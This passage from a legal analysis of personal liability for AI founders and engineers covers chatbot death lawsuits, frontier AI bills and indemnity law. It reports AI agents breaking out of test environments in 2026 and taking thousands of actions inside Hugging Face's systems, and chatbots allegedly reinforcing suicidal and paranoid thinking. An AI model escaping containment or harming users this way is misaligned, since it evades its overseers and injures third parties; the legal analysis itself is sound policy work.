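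The founders had also argued, relying on the personal participation rule, that nobody had alleged they "participated in or directed" any negligence. Conway didn't decide the point. Conway explained in a footnote that if the court had power over the founders, it would be because the company's acts counted as theirs.

Conway did not hold that AI founders are liable, or subject to jurisdiction in Florida, because of their personal part in a product. Garcia's lawyers have described the order differently. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they announced that the court had power over both men because of their "personal involvement" in the app. In September they told the court that it had already found a viable alter ego claim. Shazeer's lawyers described the order as a denial that left him free to renew his motion. The order's text supports that description.

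Shazeer renewed his motion in August 2025. Garcia provided a Senate subcommittee with filings from both sides of the dispute (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

| Disputed point | Shazeer's lawyers | Garcia's lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies the alter ego theory covers | Only companies resident in Florida, and Character.AI was based in California | Any company whose conduct gives a Florida court power over it |
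| Who controlled Character.AI | It had a working board, outside accountants and about $150 million from a 2023 funding round | Shazeer was chief executive, chairman, sole director and majority shareholder |
| Why he founded it | To advance the industry, with no thought of avoiding Google's safety rules | To escape those rules and release a chatbot quickly |

Shazeer swore that he became a minority shareholder when the funding round closed in about March 2023, and that an investor's representative joined the board soon after. Sewell started using the app in April 2023. If the court accepted Shazeer's account, he shared control during the period that mattered.

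Shazeer's lawyers argued that, whatever his motives, even founding a company to make an unsafe product isn't misuse of the corporate form, and Florida courts have held that recklessness isn't enough to show misuse either. This is a serious obstacle to using alter ego claims to reach AI decision-makers, because a founder can keep proper minutes and separate bank accounts while running a company with terrible safety practices.

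Florida courts usually don't exercise power over out-of-state employees for work done on an employer's behalf. Garcia's lawyers responded by adding the argument that this protection ends when an officer is the main participant in a wrong aimed at people in the state. They pointed to an interview in which Shazeer described the company's attitude as "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". They also relied on *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court let a California court hear a libel case against a magazine's Florida-based writer and editor. Those two had targeted one Californian, though, while Character.AI was available nationwide, and if a national launch were enough, an app's founder could be sued in every state.

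The parties agreed to settle the case in January 2026. According to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the agreement covered the company, both founders and Google, and the defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Neither report mentions a ruling on the founders' renewed motions.

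The founders had also contested jurisdiction in Texas. Shazeer denied any connection between him, the state and the families' claims in a motion quoted in *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (MLex, 2025). The families replied that the founders so dominated the company that they were its alter egos, according to *Character.AI Founders, Families, Debate Jurisdiction In Chatbot Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

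Settling with the families doesn't protect the founders from being sued by a state. In January 2026, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued the company, Shazeer and De Freitas in a Kentucky court (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.*). The founders could raise the same objection there, that they lack ties to the state.

### Sam Altman and the ChatGPT cases

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI in California avoid that dispute, because both the company and Sam Altman are based there. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Adam had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT at length. The defendants in their amended complaint, filed in October, are several OpenAI companies, Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors.

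The Raines allege that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google launch event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to attack the model and find its flaws. According to the complaint, this squeezed months of planned testing into a week. The unnamed employees are executives, managers and engineers who allegedly took part in skipping the usual tests, and the investors allegedly pushed for the early release. The amended complaint adds that OpenAI later weakened ChatGPT's rules for handling conversations about self-harm, and alleges that the company's conduct was deliberate rather than merely reckless. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death.

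California allows plaintiffs to sue people whose names they don't yet know and add the names later. If OpenAI's documents show who signed off on the shortened tests, the Raines can add that person, who could be an engineer, to their existing lawsuit even if the deadline for suing has since passed.

The allegations against Altman are stronger than a claim based on job title. An officer who overrules a specific warning has directed the conduct, as *Frances T.* requires. Causation is likely to be harder to prove. OpenAI changed the model and its rules many times in the eleven months between the launch and Adam's death. The Raines would need to show that the missing tests would have revealed how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations with a suicidal teenager, and that OpenAI would have fixed the problem. Altman can also argue that other people made the later choices. The chain of events might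 be shorter in a complaint that identified who weakened the self-harm rules, perhaps someone less prominent than Altman.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, all naming Altman. Several concern suicides, and others concern delusions or psychological harm. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that Altman and the companies designed ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and that its flattery, persistent memory and human mannerisms encouraged dependence.

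A December suit by First County Bank directly raises the question of duties to strangers. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. The bank alleges that Altman personally overrode safety objections and rushed the product out. Adams was not the person using ChatGPT, so a court that found Altman owed her a duty would go well beyond a company's duty to its customers, and much closer to the duty that a warehouse owner would need from Moss.

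The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve of these suits, including the Raines' and the bank's, into one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI and Altman supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. In the February 3 order, Judge Stephen Murphy recommended San Francisco as the location and paused the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over. The pause therefore postponed a decision on whether the allegations against Altman personally are legally sufficient. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* later confirmed that California's Judicial Council had ordered the coordination in San Francisco.

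A separate suit by Soelberg's estate is in federal court. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected a request by Altman and other defendants to dismiss it on the basis of the parallel state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither the February order nor Seeborg's ruling decides whether Altman could be personally liable. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (May 2026) described the cases as an application of traditional product liability to a new technology. That body of law is better suited to claims against OpenAI than to claims against its chief executive.

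Altman has won a dismissal in a trademark case. OpenAI sued the entrepreneur Guy Ravine in 2023 in a dispute over AI naming rights, and Ravine brought counterclaims for trademark infringement against the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2025 a federal judge in Oakland dismissed the claims against the two men but let those against OpenAI continue, according to the Daily Journal's *Court allows company claims to proceed in OpenAI v Ravine* (2025). Federal courts in California apply the participation rule to trademark disputes as well, so Altman and Brockman had no general exemption. The dismissal is a poor guide to the death cases, which rest on different facts and a different area of law. But it shows that, even in a dispute over something as close to a founder as the company's name, a court can dismiss claims against leaders at an early stage while letting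 those against the company continue.

### When a model breaks into someone else's computers

A hacked company could bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the 2026 testing incidents also raised the possibility of criminal charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to individuals as well as companies, so a prosecutor could in theory charge the manager who ran a test. Congress wrote the law with human hackers in mind, and most of its offences depend on what the defendant intended or knew.

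OpenAI ran its July test with some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards reduced. The test environment had one link to the outside, through third-party software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they took about 17,000 actions. Three lawyers at Ballard Spahr argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) that a prosecutor or civil plaintiff could call this reckless. They cite the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage.

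The difficulty with that argument is that the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI's staff intended the models to attack targets in a test, but apparently did not intend them to enter Hugging Face, and carelessness about the outside link doesn't make that entry intentional. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the models' purposeful behaviour counts as the purpose of the people running them, and no court had ruled on that when Cohen and colleagues wrote in August. Anthropic's staff would have a stronger defence over the three intrusions the company disclosed that summer, because they had told the models that there was no internet access and a configuration mistake made this untrue.

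Cohen and colleagues cite two cases that they think help a prosecutor. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers and caused far more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant to get into the computers, even if he hadn't meant to harm them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge allowed a claim that Porsche had damaged a customer's car with a remote software update. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines and Porsche chose to send the update, so neither case involved a program that escaped its makers' attempts to contain it.

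Intent would be much easier to prove against someone who learned of the access during the test. If Moss saw from the logs that the agent was inside a stranger's warehouse system and left it running to see what it would do next, the access from then on would look intentional. This gives managers another reason not to monitor tests. OpenAI's lack of monitoring was bad for safety, and it makes it harder to show that anyone there knew about the access.

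The Act also lets victims sue for damages, but Congress barred such suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim whose complaint is careless engineering will usually do better with a state negligence claim, which does not require proof of intent.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That may produce more investigations, but an executive order can't change what the statute requires. Cohen and colleagues mainly discuss companies' exposure, and advise companies to record, before a test begins, the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved reduced safeguards. A thoughtful record is good evidence against recklessness, but it also identifies people prosecutors could interview.

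### Why plaintiffs name individuals anyway

Suing Altman as well as OpenAI makes a case harder than suing OpenAI alone, so plaintiffs who name him must expect some benefit. That benefit is rarely compensation, because OpenAI is vicariously liable anyway and has far more money than he does.

Character.AI may be an exception, because its deal with Google sent a great deal of money to its owners. Shazeer swore that the company bought back all its outstanding shares, including his, around the time he left. Garcia's lawyers argued that he had made an extraordinary profit while the company's value collapsed, but Shazeer maintained that it still had enough money to operate for several years. When founders cash out before anyone sues, they may be better able to pay than the company, and suing them gives access to money that an ordinary judgment against the company would not reach.

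Naming a person as a defendant also helps plaintiffs get evidence. In the dispute over whether the court had power over him, Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents by August 2025 and faced a deposition (questioning by lawyers under oath before trial). Garcia's lawyers could have asked for some of this without suing him. But Shazeer no longer worked for Character.AI, so the company couldn't simply produce him as a witness. California courts also limit depositions of top executives who have no special knowledge of a case, but executives have a harder time invoking that protection when the claim concerns their own decisions.

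Punitive damages give plaintiffs a reason to focus on a company's leaders even if they never collect money from them. Under California law, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from an employer for an employee's misconduct must show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the malicious or oppressive conduct, or knowingly employed an unfit person. If the Raines prove that Altman overruled the safety staff, they will have part of what they need to win punitive damages against OpenAI. They could use the same proof without suing him, so this rule better explains why the complaint dwells on his decisions than why it names him as a defendant.

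Plaintiffs who expect a friendlier jury in state court also have a reason to name a local engineer or manager as a defendant. A company from another state can often move a lawsuit from state to federal court, but usually not if one of the properly named defendants lives in the state where the plaintiff sued. This probably matters little in a California suit against OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, but it could matter in a suit against an AI developer from elsewhere.

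Being a defendant still puts pressure on a founder to settle, because the founder needs lawyers, has to answer questions under oath and may see private messages appear in court filings. Tech Justice Law Project called the refusal to dismiss Shazeer and De Freitas especially notable and hoped it would make founders and developers more cautious. Garcia's case settled with both founders still in it, but Google and the company were also facing trial, and it is impossible to say how much the founders' presence contributed. Duffy reported that the terms were not immediately available, so the public doesn't know whether either founder paid anything.

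## Whether AI bills and statutes reach individuals

Garcia's case settled before any judge decided what an AI founder owes to strangers, and the cases against Altman have not produced a ruling on this either. Legislatures can specify who is liable for an AI accident, including engineers and executives, without waiting for the courts. Few AI laws and bills in the United States do this clearly. Most make a "developer" liable, define a developer as a "person" of some kind, and leave open whether that means only the company.

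In federal statutes, the word "person" covers both companies and human beings unless the context indicates otherwise, and states have similar rules. Whether a law reaches individuals therefore usually depends on the rest of the definition.

### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

Among the liability bills, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) comes closest to naming decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in July 2026 as a template for state legislators.

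The ARCH Act would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Larkfield's $6 million accident would be far too small to qualify. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own or against its design.

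The draft defines a frontier AI developer as a person that conducted or directed a training run above a set size (the suggested figure is 10^26 calculations) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The definition also covers anyone who "controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with" that developer, where control means "day-to-day managerial authority" over how AI models are built, tested or released. It excludes passive investors, lenders and licensors, and individual board members who lack that authority.

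Hale, who runs Larkfield and approves its schedules, fits the word "controls". The exception for board members supports that reading, because the drafters would hardly have needed it if the definition could never cover an individual. Moss, who has managerial authority over evaluation, is a harder case, because managing one testing programme may not amount to controlling Larkfield.

The words "is controlled by" might also cover Adeyemi. An engineer develops AI models under the day-to-day direction of managers, and in that sense is controlled by the company. Employees aren't on the list of exceptions. One of the bill's findings also attributes every catastrophe to decisions by "the persons who designed, trained, and released" the model. Even without the added words, an engineer who ran the training could be described as a person who conducted a training run and develops a frontier model.

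The case against including ordinary staff is stronger. Lawyers have long used the "controls, is controlled by" formula to describe parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies, and California's frontier AI law uses nearly the same words to define a corporate affiliate. The ARCH Act itself applies the phrase about managerial authority to parents, subsidiaries and affiliates when it sets out who is exempt. Another finding refers to a small number of actors who benefit commercially. A court would also want very clear language before holding a salaried engineer strictly liable for a billion-dollar disaster. The court would probably leave Adeyemi out, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding employees to the list of exceptions.

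An executive covered by the definition faces severe exposure. Liability is joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole loss from Hale. Hale also couldn't avoid liability by proving careful work. As the earlier safeguard example showed, even that threat may not outweigh a launch bonus.

The bill also contains an *anti-indemnity rule*, which limits agreements to pay another's liability, but it is narrower than its heading suggests. It voids any contract term that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a frontier AI developer. According to the findings, the rule targets business contracts that push liability onto the developer's customers and partners. Larkfield is a frontier AI developer, so its promise to cover Hale would remain valid.

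The ARCH Act has no provision on developers' insurance. An insurer is a person other than a frontier AI developer, and a liability policy is a contract to indemnify, so the bill's rule on indemnity contracts could be read literally to void those policies too. Because the bill is meant to get victims paid, a court would have good reason to limit the rule to the business contracts in the findings.

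The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion template, treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Its definition of "person" expressly includes individuals. It uses the same language about managerial authority as the ARCH Act, but meeting either of the two tests for a developer is enough, whereas the ARCH Act requires both. It also covers smaller harms than the ARCH Act and requires the plaintiff to show that the model was defective.

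The companion bill's anti-indemnity rule goes further by voiding terms that require anyone "in the value chain" to indemnify a frontier AI developer. The value chain includes frontier AI developers themselves, so if Hale is a frontier AI developer, Larkfield's contractual promise to pay Hale's damages would be unenforceable. The drafters may not have intended this, because the findings again criticize only contracts with outside businesses. Larkfield could still pay voluntarily, as the Las Vegas and Oklahoma City examples suggest it would. An insurer that took no part in building or distributing the model would be outside the value chain, so its policies would remain enforceable.

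The record-keeping clause, though less prominent, may expose individuals more than the definitions do. Developers would have to keep records for six years after deployment or release, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. In judging whether a model was defective, the court would also consider whether the developer documented decisions to release it despite known risks. A manager who asked for a phone call instead of an email would therefore create a problem for the company, and probably for whoever there had to explain the missing record.

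### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* is a federal product liability bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system for their own or someone else's use. The bill's definition of "person" expressly includes any individual, and its definition of designing includes training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning.

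Taken literally, this covers almost everyone who does technical work at an AI company, and most clearly those with the least power. Adeyemi works on the tests, and Moss, who manages them, perhaps counts as designing. Hale writes no code and designs nothing, so the warehouse owner would have to argue that Hale, as chief executive, "produces" the system. The ARCH Act has roughly the opposite bias because it focuses on managerial authority.

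Under the literal reading, Adeyemi would face little risk from a claim for careless design, because Adeyemi asked for the fix. But the bill also imposes strict liability for a defect that makes a product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took "all possible care". Under that provision, an engineer could owe damages for a flaw that a colleague introduced and a manager refused to repair. The provision covers defects at the time of sale or distribution, so it wouldn't apply to Larkfield's unreleased agent but could once Larkfield sold it.

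Most of the bill makes sense only if developers are businesses. They sign contracts with deployers (people or businesses that use or operate the system), give warranties, and lose control of the product when they sell it. Foreign developers must appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Hawley's office, describes suits against companies and doesn't suggest that engineers should worry about being sued. A judge who considered all of this would probably limit the definition of "developer" to those who develop AI systems as a business, though a founder working alone would still qualify.

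If the developer is insolvent or out of a court's reach, the victim may sue the deployer, to the extent that the developer would have been liable. The drafters therefore made the developer's customers the backup, rather than its executives. The liability provisions don't stop an employer or insurer from paying on an individual's behalf. The rules on contracts restrict only terms that limit the liability of developers or deployers towards customers and users.

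The bill might not help the warehouse owner. Individuals, groups of individuals, and state or federal attorneys general could sue under it, so a company that owned the warehouse would have to rely on state law, which the bill would leave in place except where the two conflict.

### Bills that followed the hacking incidents

The break-ins of summer 2026 exposed a more specific gap in the law for Congress to fill. Existing hacking law depends heavily on intent, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reported that how it applies may be unclear when an agent escapes on its own. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

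Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and developers would be liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

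The developer standard is close to negligence, although Hawley had described the plan in terms of reckless design. It would leave little room for a defence of ignorance at Larkfield. The company was testing the agent because it could hack, so Hale, Moss and Adeyemi all knew what it could do. Hale's summary left out the open internet connection, but the question would be whether the safeguards were reasonable.

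It is less certain that "developer" in this bill means people as well as firms. The law it amends defines "person" to include individuals, and Murphy said executives responsible for harmful agents could face jail. Hawley told the hearing that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", but he was talking about AI firms and their products. If the bill's definition is unclear, defence lawyers will argue that a criminal statute must clearly warn the people it punishes, and courts often resolve real doubt in a defendant's favour.

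Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is the clearest about individuals. He announced it on September 3, 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes it as a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI development. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, people who violate or try to get around the pause or the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, while entities would face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, explains that this means dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

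The penalties in the Sanders bill apply to the forbidden work itself, even if no accident occurs, so they avoid the weakness of a prison term that depends on a catastrophe. An employer or insurer also can't serve a prison sentence for the person convicted. But the bill doesn't punish people for building a permitted system carelessly. Once the pause ended, a manager who ran a lawful test on an open network could be punished only for breaking some other rule.

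Other recent federal proposals mostly focus on companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and had a discussion draft by early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but doesn't mention penalties for executives. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hugging Face and the hypothetical warehouse owner were both third parties of this kind.

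Hashim and colleagues identify three serious frontier AI bills: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan has also drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents harm them (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

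The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down or restrict their most advanced models. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action, bipartisan House bill*, from Lieu's office. Sen. Hawley's GUARD Act, on chatbots and children, has passed a Senate committee unanimously. It would impose criminal penalties, but his office describes them as applying to companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves.

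Committee approval doesn't guarantee that a bill will advance. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What the state frontier laws do to the people inside

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not create a right for victims to sue for damages.

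The penalty falls on the large developer and is small for a company of that size. If a developer promised the safeguard from the earlier example in its framework but skipped it, saving $20 million in delay costs, even a guaranteed $1 million penalty would equal only a twentieth of the savings. Publicity and the attorney general's attention might be stronger deterrents.

SB 53 may affect executives more through its whistleblower provisions. The law protects employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents from retaliation when they report a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive that report. The channel covers only catastrophic risks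 and violations of the Act, so Adeyemi's worry about the test machines might not qualify. But if a report did reach Hale, it would be much harder for Hale to tell a jury that nobody had mentioned the problem.

The test in *Frances T.* depends on what a director knew or should have known. SB 53 creates no personal liability, but its quarterly report can supply the knowledge that a negligence claim against an officer requires. Three months is a long time in AI development, though, so the report might arrive after the launch.

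New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general enforces it, and victims can't sue under it.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Could individuals be liable? | What triggers liability | Limits on who may pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Template for states | Executives who run development or release, probably; ordinary staff, probably not | A catastrophe, whatever care the developer took | Voids outsiders' contracts to cover a developer |
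| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Template for states | Much the same, with individuals named in the definition of "person" | Harm from a defective frontier model | Also voids a company's contract to cover an executive who counts as a developer |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, not passed | Anyone who designs or codes, on a literal reading | Careless design or warnings, broken warranty, dangerous defect | None on employers or insurers |
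| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, not passed | Probably, and Murphy wants executives to face jail | Hacking by an AI agent | None in published descriptions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced in September, not passed | Yes, with up to 20 years in prison | Breaking or evading the pause or ban | Nobody else can serve the sentence |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not mentioned by the sponsors | Safety violations; unintended harm to third parties | None in published descriptions |
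| California SB 53 | In force | No personal penalty | Failure to publish, report or follow the framework | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, in effect from January 1, 2027 | No personal penalty | Similar failures | None |

### Safe harbours, and whom they would protect

Safe harbour bills raise the same question about protection from liability. If a statute protects a "developer", an injured person needs to know whether it also protects the manager who made the decision.

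SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability for critical harms. A critical harm is at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or enables by helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To be protected, a developer must have published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and must have published a report on the model at release. A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly is not protected.

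The ARCH Act would impose strict liability at the same threshold of 100 deaths. If a released model killed 120 people in a cyberattack it launched itself, a developer that had been careless but had followed its published plan would owe full damages under the ARCH Act and nothing under SB 3444. If the attack killed 60, neither text would apply and an ordinary negligence claim could go ahead, so under SB 3444 a careless developer could be better off after the larger disaster.

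The conditions are not demanding. A developer writes its own protocol, can redact it to protect trade secrets, and can skip the requirements for a model if it foresees no material difference from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The conditions are all written for model releases, so the bill is poorly suited to accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

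Whether SB 3444 would protect individuals depends on its definition of a developer as "a person or organization that has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. Because the definition lists organisations separately, "person" could well mean a human being. The engineers who trained the model would then be developers, and so would a chief executive who ordered the training. Moss and Adeyemi, who only tested it, would not, which would be an odd result for a safety statute.

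The conditions for the protection, however, suggest that only the company can earn it, since the developer has to publish documents on "its website", which an individual engineer doesn't do. Under an older edition of the *Restatement of Agency*, employees don't automatically share the protection, because an agent does not have the principal's immunities even when acting on the principal's instructions. A court might still extend the protection to staff, but it would have to infer that the legislature can't have meant to leave them exposed.

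A safe harbour that covered only the company would make individuals more attractive to sue. If Larkfield had immunity, Moss would be the only defendant left, much as the officer is usually the main defendant in a police case. If Larkfield paid the judgment against Moss, the victims would still get the company's money, but more slowly and only by blaming a particular manager.

The PREP Act, a 2005 federal statute that limits the liability of makers and distributors of vaccines and other emergency treatments, expressly covers their officials, agents and employees. Legislators could use similar wording in SB 3444 to protect Moss, but victims would then have nobody to sue for ordinary carelessness.

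Even if a safe harbour covered only companies, courts would still examine individuals' conduct. The exception for recklessness requires proof of state of mind, which for a company means the state of mind of its people. If the 120 deaths followed a warning like Adeyemi's, the email and Moss's reply would be the central evidence against Larkfield, whether or not Moss was a defendant.

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Assignments Committee the same day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill status page, *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026). The bill has not become law.

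Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish and update technical documentation about what a model does and how it fails. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

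The RISE Act does single out individuals, but only the professionals who use the system. A doctor who relied on a wrong answer would remain answerable to the patient, while the developer who documented the model's weaknesses would not. That makes sense if the doctor is well placed to catch the error. But the Act gives the engineer or executive who decided how much testing the medical answers needed no new incentive except to document the failures they find. If an injured patient sued an engineer personally, the same question would arise as under SB 3444, which is whether the developer's protection also covers its staff.

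Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, proposed in 2025 that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join one, met its safety standards and submitted to its checks would be protected from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing its models. A body that tolerated bad practice could lose its authorisation. The proposal has no statutory text of its own, so legislators who adopted it would have to decide whether a certified company's staff share the protection.

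Ball's scheme has an advantage over SB 3444 because someone other than the developer would set the standards and check compliance. But it may also create a new group of decision-makers, the certifiers, with an interest in keeping the developers who pay them as clients. The scheme protects against liability for misuse by others, so it would not obviously cover an agent that escapes from a test, where no user misused anything. Moss and Larkfield would both remain exposed to the warehouse owner's claim.

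### Europe and China

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have to write it into their national laws. It makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence or, in some cases, presume that the product was defective.

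The directive is aimed at businesses. The possible defendants are the manufacturer and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU or hard to identify, importers, authorised representatives, distributors and some online platforms. A manufacturer can be a "natural or legal person", so the directive covers a programmer who sells software on their own. It should not cover an employee of a larger company, because manufacturers are not liable if they prove that they did not put the product on the market, and an employee does not do that.

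Where no EU-based manufacturer is available, the victim turns to another business in the supply chain, much as victims turn to the deployer under the AI LEAD Act. The warehouse owner would gain little from the new rules, which compensate only people, not companies, and exclude property used solely for professional purposes. National law still governs claims against individuals for carelessness. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

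Chinese law more often allows personal fines alongside the company's fine. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, allow fines of up to 10 million yuan on a company for the most serious security failures and up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) on "directly responsible" supervisors and other staff. The 2023 rules on public generative AI services refer violations to this law and to the laws on data security and personal information, which contain similar personal fines. Regulators can impose these fines even if nobody has been injured, and they decide who was directly responsible.

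China's regulators have used such a power against a company's top executives. In July 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for breaking data and cybersecurity laws, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The individual fines were the maximum, and each was about one eight-thousandth of Didi's.

"Directly responsible" staff could include both Moss and Adeyemi, so there is a risk that officials will pick the person closest to the accident, as in the Arizona case against Vasquez. Didi is encouraging on that point, though it is a single, very prominent case. A fine of this size would hurt Moss, who has savings of $300,000, far more than a wealthy founder. The greater threat to the founder is probably another penalty in the personal information law, which lets regulators temporarily ban responsible individuals from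 serving as directors or senior managers.

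## Who would pay if an individual were held liable

A fine like the one on Didi's chief executive, or an award of damages, costs the person money only if nobody reimburses them. If a jury held Hale, Larkfield's chief executive, personally liable, the cost to Hale would depend on what Larkfield had promised its officers and what its insurers had agreed to cover. Companies usually arrange both long before anyone sues.

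### What a Delaware company may pay

Anthropic and the business that runs OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), sets the rules on indemnification. If an outsider sues a director, officer, employee or agent over their work, the company may pay that person's legal costs, settlement, judgment and fines. The person must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's best interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful.

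This tests loyalty to the company rather than care towards strangers. A chief executive who cut short the safety tests to launch before a rival may have been careless with the public while sincerely trying to help the shareholders. Moss refused Adeyemi's fix in order to protect a launch date that Larkfield wanted, so Moss would probably pass.

An executive convicted under the Park doctrine, even by guilty plea, may still have a claim to reimbursement from the company. Marc Hermelin pleaded guilty as K-V Pharmaceutical's responsible officer, then sued the company for indemnification. In 2012 a Delaware judge held that the plea did not decide whether Hermelin had acted in good faith, and asked for more evidence.

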